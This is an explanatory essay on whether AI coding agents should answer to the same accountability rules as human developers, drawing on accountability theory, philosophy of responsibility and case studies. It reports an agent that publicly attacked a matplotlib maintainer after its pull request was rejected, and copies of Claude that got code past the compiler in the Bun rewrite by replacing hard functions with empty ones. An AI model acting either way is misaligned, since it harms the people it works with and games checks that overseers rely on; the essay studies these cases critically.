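# Whether AI systems that help build a platform should answer to the same rules as its human builders

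## What counts as a builder, a platform and an accountability rule

Software that many people depend on usually comes with rules for the people who build it. Anyone who wants to change a shared project has to test the change, let others inspect it and fix whatever it breaks, and the project can shut out contributors who keep ignoring these rules. Most such rules date from when only people could follow or break them. AI systems now do a good part of the same work, so those who run software projects have to decide whether the rules also apply to the AI systems or only to the people who use them.

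A platform is any website, service or shared software project that people other than its makers depend on, such as a social network, a payment service or a free charting library that other programs load. A builder is any person or AI system that designs, writes, reviews or maintains part of a platform. Calling an AI system a builder implies that it does some of this work, but not that it understands the work or has any interest in how the platform turns out.

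### From a suggested line to a finished change

In the simplest kind of AI contribution, a tool suggests how to finish the line a programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Coding agents take on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and other software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

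GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, sells an agent of this kind. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a person can assign it a reported problem much as they would to a colleague. The agent works in its own temporary computing environment, where it searches the code, drafts a plan, edits a separate copy and runs the automated tests. Then it opens a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes that others can read, comment on, and accept or refuse. Before it asks a person to look, it also runs an automated review of its changes and revises them, according to a GitHub product announcement. Each session lasts at most 59 minutes and can start automatically, either on a schedule or when somebody reports a problem.

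"AI contributor" here means any AI system whose output becomes part of a platform, whether a person directs each step or the system works alone. The amount of direction matters because it affects how much of the output a person has seen. A programmer who accepts suggestions line by line has at least seen every line, while someone who hands an agent twenty tasks in a morning may have read little more than the titles of the pull requests.

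Coding agents are now common, though nobody can say exactly how common. Robbes and colleagues, cited by Milanese and colleagues, found traces of them, such as bot accounts, branch names and co-author lines, in between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 active GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's store of code) as of February 2026. Agent work without such traces looks like a person's, so the true share is probably higher. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) could already draw on 37,623 pull requests by five commercial agents and a matched group of people, taken from 2,807 repositories over a period that ended in July 2025.

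Several parties are involved when an AI system contributes to a platform. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the system to work and can stop it. The model developer is the company that trained the system's underlying model. A maintainer has the authority to accept or reject changes to a software project. Users depend on the finished platform, and most never see its code. One person can fill two of these roles, as when a maintainer runs an agent on her own project.

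*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analyses an incident from early 2026 that involved all of these parties. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating AI agents, submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a charting library for Python. The project rejected it, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on one of the maintainers. The agent had an account, a blog and a human-sounding name, and its operator could not be identified for more than a week.

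Maintainers hold the formal power in these arrangements. GitHub's agent, for instance, acts on a comment only if it comes from somebody with permission to change the repository, and GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) says that person has "the final say". But people often leave no record of using that power. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 9,616 pull requests by agents and reports that 69.9% had either no recorded review or reviews by other agents only. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI agents both write and review a change, and they caution that a person may also have looked without leaving a record they could count. In the same repositories, agents alone reviewed 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that had any review, and 52.93% of the human-written ones.

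### What it takes to hold someone to account

People often use "accountable" to praise officials or firms that behave well. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, distinguishes this use from a narrower one, in which accountability is an arrangement that lets one party call another to account. Rules for builders are accountability in the narrower sense.

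Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a body of professional peers. In a software project it is usually the maintainers, so the arrangement is closest to what Bovens calls professional accountability, where fellow practitioners set and enforce the standards.

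Each part of the definition excludes something. An actor that explains itself only when it chooses to is not accountable, because it has no duty to explain. Publishing records is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Giving orders is control, which need not involve any explanation. A coding agent that logs every step and stops when someone presses a button is transparent and under control, but it may still not be accountable to anybody.

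Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to apply to an AI agent. Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possibility of consequences is only supplying information, though the forum need not actually impose any. He counts rewards, bad publicity and a forum's power to block what the actor wants to do, so a refused pull request would qualify. It is less clear that the refusal is a consequence *for the agent*, which may have nothing to lose. The matplotlib agent posted an apology and went straight on submitting changes elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues compare being accountable to being a company director, since institutions confer both statuses on those they expect to be able to do the job. For accountability, the job is to justify conduct, submit to judgement and face what follows. They doubt that any AI system qualifies.

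Accountability should be distinguished from causation, moral responsibility and liability. In an example of causation from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a guest knocks over a valuable vase because a running child has barged into him. He helped cause the breakage, but nobody should blame him for it. Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a passer-by who deserves praise for pulling a child out of a burning car. Philosophers often tie moral responsibility to control and knowledge, and the guest lacked control. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm, and it can exist without blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* cites an offence of letting polluting matter into protected waters, which a person commits even if he had no way of knowing.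 The law allows such convictions, though the paper calls them unjust.

Someone can be accountable for harm before we know whether they are to blame. Suppose you find your parked car smashed and a neighbour admits to having driven into it. According to the same paper, you do not yet know whether she was careless or was swerving to save a child, but you can expect an explanation at once and criticise her if she shrugs and walks off. Similarly, when a change is faulty, maintainers want to hear what happened before they decide whether anybody did wrong.

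Someone can escape blame through an excuse or an exemption. An excuse clears a responsible agent of one act. If a bus lurches and throws a stranger onto your foot, resentment would be out of place, though you could rightly resent him for stamping on it. An exemption applies to the kind of agent that nobody can hold responsible at all, such as a two-year-old, even one who stamps on your foot on purpose. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013), the source of the bus example, draws the same distinction and treats children as exempt, though it follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in counting both as "excusing conditions". The distinction matters a great deal for AI contributors. "The operator gave it the wrong instructions" is an excuse, which would make sense only for something that could in principle be to blame, whereas "It is only software" is an exemption that covers every act the system will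 ever perform.

### Seven rules for human builders

Projects and companies word their rules differently, but most of what they ask of a human builder comes down to seven demands:

1. Disclose who you are, so that others know whom they are dealing with and whom to ask later.
2. Meet the standards of conduct. These are rules about how to do the work, such as testing a change before submitting it.
3. Accept review: let others read the change, and revise or withdraw it if they object.
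4. Sign off, which means stating formally that the contribution is lawful and that you stand behind it.
5. Explain on request why you did what you did, above all after a failure.
6. Repair damage, by correcting the fault and sometimes by compensating the people it hurt.
7. Accept sanctions, the consequences a project or employer imposes on a builder for breaking a rule, such as loss of access.

Only some of these are accountability in Bovens's strict sense, which concerns past conduct. Explaining, submitting to judgement and accepting sanctions fit that definition exactly. Disclosure identifies who can be called to account before the forum. Standards and sign-off come earlier, with standards setting out what the builder will later have to answer for and sign-off committing the builder to meet them.

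Owners of software repositories may already be deciding, in a small way, whether to exempt an AI from rules that bind people. Some repositories accept changes only from named authors, and GitHub acknowledges that its agent cannot comply with certain rules of this sort. By default, GitHub blocks the agent. In many cases the owner can instead list the agent as a "bypass actor", which lifts the rule for the agent and leaves it in force for everyone else.

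### Two readings of "the same rules"

The demand that AI contributors answer to the same rules as people can mean that their work must meet the same standards, so a change written by an AI goes through the same tests, review and legal checks as one written by a person. It can also mean that whoever makes a change bears the consequences, so an AI system that makes a faulty change must itself explain it, fix it and lose its access.

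For human builders, it makes no practical difference whether a rule covers the code or who answers for it, since the person who wrote the bad code is also the person a project can question or expel. With AI, the system writes the code and someone else answers for it. One of the experts Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner. A town can consistently forbid all dogs to bite and fine only their owners. Likewise, a maintainer can require an agent's code to pass the same tests as a person's and still think it pointless to punish the agent. Two people may therefore both agree to "the same rules" and disagree about what should happen after a failure.

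There are three main answers to the question of who should be bound.

Full binding applies all seven rules to the AI contributor itself, including the consequences. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, lean this way for sufficiently autonomous systems. They expect that such agents will have to answer "similarly to other users", meaning the people who put AI models to work, and they want this in addition to holding developers accountable. Some legal scholars have gone further and proposed making AI systems directly liable. A defender of full binding has to explain what would count as a consequence for software.

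Others would exempt AI contributors and hold only people to account. Nguyen and colleagues' argument supports this view. They argue that nobody can sue an AI system or make it feel remorse, so institutions should make people liable, regardless of fault if necessary. The difficulty is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. An operator who took every reasonable care may object to paying for harm she could neither foresee nor prevent.

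The remaining answer is to divide the rules between AI and human contributors. An AI would have to follow the rules it can follow, such as testing its changes, while people would take on the rules that require someone who can make a promise or pay a bill. A careless division could leave a rule with nobody responsible for it, or leave a human signature on work that no human has read.

Choosing among the answers takes several decisions, made in order. The first is what the AI contributed and whether it has anything at stake in the platform, because a system that corrects spelling raises few of the problems that a system in charge of the login page does. The second is whether an AI system can be responsible for anything at all and, if it cannot, whether exempting it shows it disrespect. The third is whether an AI contributor can answer to each of the seven rules. The fourth is which particular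 people must take on the responsibilities it cannot bear. Sanctions come last, because nobody can choose a penalty before knowing who will receive it.

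## Measuring what the AI contributed and whether it has a stake

The simplest argument for binding AI contributors to the rules is based on their influence. Whoever shapes what other people depend on should answer to those people for it, and that includes AI contributors. The argument is attractive because it seems to work without a theory of mind. If influence is enough, a project only has to measure how much of its platform the AI built.

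### Causing an outcome and choosing it

The usual reply is that causing an outcome is not the same as choosing it. A frost can burst a water main and cut off a town's water, but nobody holds the frost responsible. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run, produces every instruction in the finished software, and nobody holds it responsible either. Perhaps an AI contributor is just a better compiler that accepts English.

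The trouble with this comparison is that a request in English leaves most of the details open, and the AI fills them in. In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated a program called Bun from one programming language into another. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the translation, wanted the new program to behave like the old one. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory, and Claude set the block size to 64 as a temporary stand-in, though nobody had asked for that number. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects ran into.

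*Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* (Khosrowi, Finn and Clark, 2024) defines control as the power to make an output turn out one way rather than another, which requires no intention. It treats control as zero-sum, so whatever control the user does not exercise falls to the system. A user can also have control without using it, provided she would have stepped in successfully if the output had gone wrong. By this definition, an engineer who reads a change and would have caught the 64 has control over it, but if she merges the change unread, the AI has control.

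But compilers also choose among options nobody specified, such as which part of the processor holds a number while the program adds to it. We don't mind, because the program still behaves as the programmer wrote it, provided the compiler works. An AI's choices can change what the program does to its users. So the reply holds only for choices that users would notice, and most lines of code don't involve any.

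Even then, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. If an AI settled something that matters to users, somebody should be able to explain the choice and correct it. It doesn't follow that the AI should, because "whoever shapes" already assumes that the shaper is able to answer. A river shapes the town on its banks, but the town appoints an engineer to answer for the floods. Measuring influence can show a project where it needs somebody to answer, which is useful because an operator cannot explain a choice she never noticed.

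### Three measures that can disagree

The easiest thing to measure is the AI's share of the code, meaning the lines it wrote divided by all the lines the project merged in the same period. Because this treats every line alike, a thousand lines of translated menu text count for far more than the single line that determines whether a stranger can open your account.

The share of design decisions the AI made is a measure that better suits the argument from influence. A project can estimate it by listing the choices that had a real alternative and that users would notice, then recording who settled each one. Khosrowi and colleagues propose testing a contribution by asking how the result would have differed without the contributor. They concede that such questions are hard to answer in practice. Two honest people could also easily list different decisions.

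A project can also compare what the AI proposed with what went live and measure the share of changes that people accepted without substantive edits. A high share could mean that the code was good or that nobody read it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, about seven in ten agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

The results can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A website that sells concert tickets merges 100 changes in a month. An AI agent writes 80 of them, and people write the other 20.

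| Measure (invented figures) | Count | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 18,000 of 20,000 | 90% |
| Design decisions | 5 of 25 | 20% |
| AI's changes accepted without substantive human change | 48 of 80 | 60% |

The percentages in the table don't show which changes most need somebody to answer for them. A newspaper could truthfully call this site 90% AI-built, and the owner could truthfully reply that people made four out of five decisions. But suppose that four of the five decisions the AI settled were in changes that nobody altered. One of them keeps customers logged in for 30 days, and another stores their receipts in a folder that anyone with the address can open. Somebody needs to answer for those four changes much more urgently than for the other 96.

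An AI can also have a large influence on a platform's design without writing any of its code. An engineer who follows all of an AI's advice on designing a site but types the code herself will report an AI share of zero. On Moltbook, a social network whose founder said he had written none of its code, the AI share would be close to 100%, but we would still not know who had decided how to protect users' data.

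### What Google and Anthropic count

The best-known figures are reported by companies about themselves. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the code.

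This is a share of new code only. We can't infer much from the approval about how much people changed, because an engineer can approve a change after rewriting half of it or after glancing at its title. We also can't infer the industry's share from Google's. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Their estimate uses a looser definition than Google's. Fortune (2026) mentions a study in the journal *Science* that examined the code itself and attributed to AI about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers write on GitHub. This is the only one of the three figures that isn't self-reported, but it covers only one programming language on one site.

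By October 2026, Google CEO Sundar Pichai no longer thought the percentage of code written by AI was meaningful, since AI now influences nearly every line the company ships, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its latest AI coding system, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer. Mint cautions that the figures don't establish how much of this Argon caused or whether it will last. For accountability, counting reversals has the advantage of giving some indication of quality, but unlike the percentage, it doesn't separate the AI's work from anyone else's.

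Anthropic is more open about its method. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines that reached production and that it can trace to Claude. It calls the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes files generated by ordinary software rather than people. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experiments that never reach customers.

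Some scepticism is still warranted, because Anthropic sells Claude and outsiders cannot inspect the code. When articles in 2025 reported that AI was already writing 90% of it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that this was probably untrue. The following January, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune a range of 70% to 90%. I think the claim that AI writes most of the code is well supported, but the exact figure is uncertain.

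Neither company's figures include the share of design decisions made by AI, though Anthropic describes the division of work in words. It says people there still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remains well behind them at choosing which goals to pursue. The method can matter a great deal to users. If the goal is to let customers reset their passwords, for example, the method includes whether the reset link expires after ten minutes or never.

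### How Claude rewrote Bun

Sumner's account of Bun is useful because he describes who decided what. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust, the new language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

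Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Claude then proposed when the program should release each piece of memory, other copies of Claude checked the proposals for errors, and Sumner read them. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies worked in parallel on all 1,448. One copy translated a file, two checked the translation for errors, and another corrected them. None of the code worked at first. The copies cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and then fixed failing tests until Bun's existing tests passed on every operating system it supports. The job took eleven days and added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

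Claude therefore wrote nearly all of the new Rust code but made few of the major decisions. Sumner chose to use Rust, convert everything at once, and copy the old structure closely instead of improving it along the way. That structure came from years of human work in Zig. Claude settled many smaller matters, including the 64.

The remaining measure, the share accepted without human change, is unreliable here. Sumner watched the work for most of the eleven days, but when he found a fault he usually changed Claude's instructions and had it redo the code. At one point Claude was getting files past the compiler by replacing the difficult functions with empty ones, and he stopped this by adding a rule for the reviewing copies. Counting the lines he edited by hand would understate his involvement, since he directed the work throughout. But he could not have read the whole finished change, which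 would have required reading more than a line a second, day and night, for eleven days.

The outcome seems to have been good. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed, and 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are fixed in the new one. He is an interested party, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. Willison (2026) independently checked one part of his account by searching his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It already contained the unreleased version of Bun, so people were depending on the new code. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because Claude had a finished program to copy and tests that made over a million checks, neither of which is available to somebody building a new platform.

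### Four meanings of "stake"

People who doubt that influence is enough often add that a builder should have a stake in the platform. "Stake" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

One kind of stake concerns welfare. A being has this kind of stake in a platform if its life can go better or worse depending on what happens to the platform. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of either. It doesn't claim that any existing system has welfare. What a model says about its own feelings is poor evidence, since it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Even an AI with welfare might have no stake in the platform, because an agent whose session has ended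 is not around to suffer when the payment page later fails.

Goals are easier to find, at least in a thin sense. Coding agents pursue tasks over many steps and adjust when something fails. Sumner says he never let the copy of Claude that wrote the code review it, because that copy "wants the code to get accepted". Khosrowi and colleagues hold that generative systems lack intentions, so they can exercise control but not leadership. Whichever description is right, these goals are narrow. The copies of Claude that emptied out functions got the code to compile but made Bun worse. If they had a goal, it was to finish the task, and a builder who cares about a platform wants more than that.

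A reputation is a record that others use to decide whom to trust. Models and products have reputations, and a maintainer who has had three bad pull requests from one agent will check the fourth more carefully. But it is mostly the model developer that benefits or suffers, by gaining or losing customers. An agent with a lasting account, like the one in the matplotlib incident, is a harder case because people can remember it and refuse its work, though nothing that agent did afterwards suggests that a refusal mattered to it.

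US copyright law protects only works by human beings, as Guan (2026) explains in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*. The Copyright Office refuses to protect what a machine produced entirely by itself, but it does register the human part of a joint work. Claude owns none of Bun and drew no wages for it. The $165,000 is what Anthropic would have charged a customer for the computing.

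### When a model reviews its own work

An AI can behave as if it had a stake without having any of these, because language models tend to rate their own output too highly. This matters now that projects use AI to review what AI wrote.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models score summaries of news articles, some their own and some by other models or people. The models gave their own summaries higher scores than human judges did. They also identified their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the favouritism grew too, which suggests that recognition and preference are related.

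A model might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Much of the preference was justified, since strong models were often correct. But models also tended to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Strong models were wrong less often than weak ones, but when they were wrong they did so more. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this tendency. The pattern is a problem for code review, because a reviewer is there to catch the author's mistakes.

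As a precaution, Sumner gave the reviewing copies only the change itself, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume it was faulty. Withholding the reasoning may not be enough, since the models in these experiments favoured their own text even with no memory of writing it. The instruction to assume a fault probably helps more because it works against the bias directly. The reviewers caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, but both they and the tests missed the 19 regressions. Without a comparison group, such as reviewers running on another company's model, nobody can tell how many of those regressions a more independent reviewer would have found.

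Anthropic's evidence on this is weaker than it first appears. The company estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. It credits that code to its engineers, so the result shows that Claude can find people's mistakes but not how well it finds its own. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. It did check for bias in a separate exercise, in which a Claude judge compared next steps suggested by the company's models with those of human researchers. Anthropic added 127 cases in which the researcher's choice was strong, and the judge preferred the model's suggestion in only about 20% of them. So the judge doesn't always favor the models, but the check could have missed a milder bias.

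### Accountability without a stake

Even if an AI contributor has no stake in the platform beyond finishing its task, it would be odd to exempt it from the rules for that reason, because we hold many people accountable who have no share in what they build. A salaried engineer at a payment company may own none of its stock and dislike its product, but she still has to explain why her change took the service down. We even forbid auditors from having a financial interest in the firms they examine, because we want their findings to be independent of it.

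Having a stake in a platform doesn't make someone accountable for how it's built. A shopkeeper whose income passes through a payment company has far more at stake than an engineer who works there, but the shopkeeper isn't accountable for the company's code.

The engineer does have something to lose, though. She wants to keep her salary and professional reputation, and her employer can threaten both. An auditor can lose a licence. Neither needs a stake in the *platform* to be easy to sanction, because they have a stake in something else. A coding agent has no salary or licence, and if nothing matters to it, no penalty can change its behaviour by making it worse off. Blocking its access still protects users, whether or not the agent minds. The lack of a stake therefore weakens the part of accountability that depends on consequences, but a project can still demand tests, records and review.

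Interests also affect what others owe the AI. If a future system could be harmed by being removed from a project, or had aims of its own that deserved weight, it would be unfair to exclude it without considering its side. We give human contributors a hearing partly for this reason and partly because their accounts of what they did may help find the fault. An AI agent's account may already help in the same way, even if the agent has no interests, just as a flight recorder's data can.

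### Credit for the work and blame for the faults

Agents now often appear as co-authors in a project's history. One could argue from symmetry that nobody may take credit for a contribution and refuse the blame for it. By that reasoning, if Claude is credited for the new Bun, it should also take the blame for the 64.

Khosrowi and colleagues propose a framework for assigning credit, which they call collective-centered creation. They argue that the output of a generative system has no single creator. Users, the system, its developers and the people whose work was used to train it may all have contributed, and each deserves credit by degree. The relevant features include whether the result would have differed without the contributor, how much control and originality the contributor brought, how much time and effort they spent, how directly they produced the result, whether they led by steering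 towards an intended result, and whether they worked without detailed guidance. No feature is sufficient on its own or required in every case.

The ratings below are one way to apply the framework to Bun. They are judgements based on Sumner's account, and others might rate some items differently.

| Feature | Sumner | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made to the result | High | High |
| Control | High over the plan, low over single lines | Low over the plan, high over single lines |
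| Originality | Moderate | Low, since it copied an existing design |
| Time and effort | Eleven days of supervision | Up to 64 copies at once |
| Leadership | High | None, for lack of intentions |
| Independence | High | Partial |
| Directness | Moderate | High |

Both qualify as creators. So do the programmers who wrote the Zig code that Claude translated, and their case makes the symmetry argument look doubtful. They deserve credit for a design that survives in every file, but nobody would blame them for the 64.

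The framework itself contains similar cases. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, once produced code very close to that of a Texas A&M computer scientist without naming him. Khosrowi and colleagues count him as a co-creator, assuming that Copilot would have done worse without his code in its training data. If somebody put that output into a hospital's booking system and it failed, he should not be blamed, since he knew nothing about its use there. Conversely, model developers rarely count as creators of a particular output, because they only made it possible, but under the framework they are responsible for a model's general tendencies, such as producing racist images.

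Its defenders have a counterargument. Suppose someone types a harmless request and unexpectedly gets pictures full of racist stereotypes. It seems wrong to hold him responsible for them, and if the system cannot be a creator either, there may be nobody to credit or hold responsible. The defenders add that we would readily credit a friend who sketched the pictures at his request, so refusing to credit a system that did the same work assumes what it should prove. This is a fair point about credit, but it doesn't show that the system is to blame, because there are other candidates besides the user, such as the developer, whom the framework includes.

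Much of the confusion comes from the word "credit", which can mean a record of who produced what or a form of praise. We credit a wet spring with a good harvest without admiring the spring. "Blame" has the same two uses, and the programming command *git blame* only shows who last changed each line. Within each use, credit and blame should be applied consistently. If we record Claude as the source of a fast new parser, we should also record it as the source of the 64, and a company that advertises its model's successes shouldn't record the failures as "user error". Likewise, anyone who thinks Claude deserves admiration for the port has to allow that it could deserve reproach. But recording what Claude produced doesn't commit anyone to praising it, so it doesn't commit them to morally blaming it either.

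A project that leaves AI out of its history, for fear of treating software as a colleague, therefore loses information it needs to fix mistakes. When the receipts folder turns out to be open to the public, the people fixing it will want to know which model wrote the change that exposed it, what instructions the model had, and what else it wrote that week.

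## Testing whether an AI system can be responsible for what it builds

A project can record that Claude chose the 64 without blaming Claude for it. Many people would say that blaming Claude makes no sense, because software cannot be responsible for what it does. If they are right, an AI contributor is exempt from any rule that applies only to responsible builders, just as a two-year-old would be.

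This is several objections in one. People who make it may mean that an AI lacks control over what it does, doesn't know what it is doing, ignores reasons, has no grasp of right and wrong, cannot stand by what it says, or won't persist over time. A coding agent could meet some of these conditions for responsibility and fail others, and the seven rules don't all depend on the same ones.

### Six conditions applied to a coding agent

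Control is the easiest condition for a coding agent to meet. It picks which files to edit, tries one approach, drops it and tries another. Compatibilists, the philosophers who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes fix everything they do, ask only whether an action came from the person's own decision-making in the right way. By that test, a coding agent can have control even if training and instructions it didn't choose settled all its decisions, just as people can have control without choosing their genes or upbringing. A stronger objection is that a developer can shape a model's habits deliberately and in detail, and an operator can rewrite its instructions halfway through a job, which is more power than any parent has over a child. This is a reason to hold the developer and the operator responsible too, but it doesn't show that the agent had no control.

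It is harder to judge whether an agent knows what it is doing. It can usually tell you which functions a change affects and what will happen if the input is empty, but these answers may draw only on practice at producing plausible ones. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises experiments showing that models can partly predict their own behaviour, describe habits they acquired in training and recognise text they wrote. In one study, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model, checked whether the model's reports about itself changed, and found a limited and highly unreliable form of self-awareness.

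The best reply is that a builder has to know what the change does, which doesn't require knowing how its own mind works. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) notes that people are also poor at knowing how their own minds work, and are good at inventing reasons after the event. Maintainers can check whether an agent understands a change by asking it to predict a result and then running the code. Agents are more likely to lack knowledge of the context around the change. For example, Claude could presumably have worked out how many names Bun could hold with a block size of 64, but that wouldn't help a builder who didn't know that some projects need more.

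An agent also responds to reasons, at least in that it revises its work when a test fails or a reviewer objects. But it may be responding to the wrong thing. The copies of Claude that replaced difficult functions with empty ones were responding to compiler errors and missed the reason for compiling a program, which is to run it. People do this too. Gogoshin gives the example of a driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a penalty, and we still hold such drivers responsible. So responsibility can't require an agent to always act for the best reason, but it probably requires that the agent be able to. A project can test for this ability by changing the reason and keeping the check the same. For example, a maintainer could tell the agent that blind customers use a page, leave the automated tests unchanged, and see whether the agent labels the buttons for screen readers.

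Moral understanding means grasping why an act wrongs somebody. If you ask an agent whether a ticket site may keep customers' receipts in a folder anyone can open, it will typically explain why this would be a breach of trust. A sceptic will answer that the agent has learned from thousands of such explanations and can produce another without caring about any customer. The best reply is that a system that could identify the victims in cases unlike any in its training would do much of what we want moral understanding for. We still wouldn't know whether it felt anything, and some accounts of responsibility require feeling.

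Owning a commitment means treating it as binding later, when keeping it has become inconvenient. A person who apologised and then carried on as the matplotlib agent did would have broken her word, but it is unclear whether the agent ever gave its word. An operator can partly make up for this by storing an agent's promises in a file and loading it at the start of each session, much as people rely on contracts and calendars, but the operator can also delete the file. Fenoglio thinks no such improvement could be enough, because undertaking a commitment means having a position among others who can challenge you and penalise you if you fail, and no test of an agent's abilities could show that it has one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

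A responsible builder also has to last long enough to answer for its work. A session of GitHub's agent lasts less than an hour. It is hard to say whether the builder of the new Bun was one copy of Claude, all of them or the model they ran on. An account can outlast the model behind it, so a complaint about a change made in March may reach a different system in June. Projects can handle the practical problem by keeping logs tied to an account, but that doesn't settle who is to blame. A new minister can explain her predecessor's decision from the files without being to blame for it, and an agent that reads the log of an earlier session may be in the same position.

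### Resentment and the objective attitude

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson started from how people actually hold one another responsible, instead of using a list of conditions to establish whether somebody is responsible and then deciding how to treat them. People hold one another responsible largely through what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment when someone wrongs us, indignation when someone wrongs others, and gratitude when someone goes out of their way for us. These attitudes respond to the good or ill will that people show, so we resent a stranger who stamps on our foot but not one who falls onto it when the bus lurches.

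Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take towards a person. In the participant attitude, we treat someone as a party to a relationship, who owes us some regard and can resent us in turn. In the objective attitude, we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. We take the objective attitude towards those we exempt from blame, such as small children, and we can also take it towards an ordinary adult for a while to escape the strain of a quarrel. A maintainer who receives an abusive message from an AI agent could take the participant attitude and write back that it ought to be ashamed of itself, or she could take the objective attitude, block the account and look for the setting that caused the message.

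Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, ask when the participant attitude would fit a machine. They follow the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who reads Strawson as tying membership of the moral community to the capacities its members ordinarily have. These include feeling the reactive attitudes, recognising them as demands for better treatment, and responding to those demands. On their account, a machine is responsible only if people are disposed to hold reactive attitudes toward it and it really has those capacities. Weak AI, as they define it, may behave just like a person but has no will or inner life, so resenting it would be like resenting the coffee table you banged your knee on. Strong AI behaves like a person and has an inner life. They conclude that weak AI is never responsible, while a strong AI with the right emotional capacities may be.

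They also consider whether weak AI might join the moral community simply by becoming so common that it has a part in most moral decisions. They answer that numbers make no difference, because even if 55% of the world's people were three or younger, we wouldn't blame a three-year-old for murder.

Their conclusion about weak AI is true almost by definition, since something without a will cannot show ill will. They give less help to people running a project, who need to know which kind of AI they are dealing with. They say we must judge by observable features, as we do with our neighbours, whose minds we can't see into either. But they allow that a weak AI could behave indistinguishably from a person, so watching it could not tell us which kind it is. We have further evidence about our neighbours' minds, because they are built as we are. The emotional requirement is debatable too. Many of us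 would call an engineer responsible if she felt neither guilt nor resentment but understood what she owed her users and reliably provided it. Still, the account supplies a sensible default for today's coding agents. Nobody has shown that they have the emotions it requires, so resenting them is probably a mistake.

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues for the objective attitude by a different route. He borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea that we hold people responsible in three ways, any of which can apply without the others. We may think badly of someone's character, find fault with their judgement, or be angry at their lack of regard for others. Many people despise a psychopath's character, for instance, even if they accept that he cannot grasp why cruelty is wrong. Tollon thinks current AI is exempt in all three ways. It has no character of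 its own, because it cares about nothing and any values it stands for come from the people who made it. It has no judgement to criticise, because it can at most explain how it reached a result, not justify it. And it cannot weigh other people's interests, so it cannot show them too little regard.

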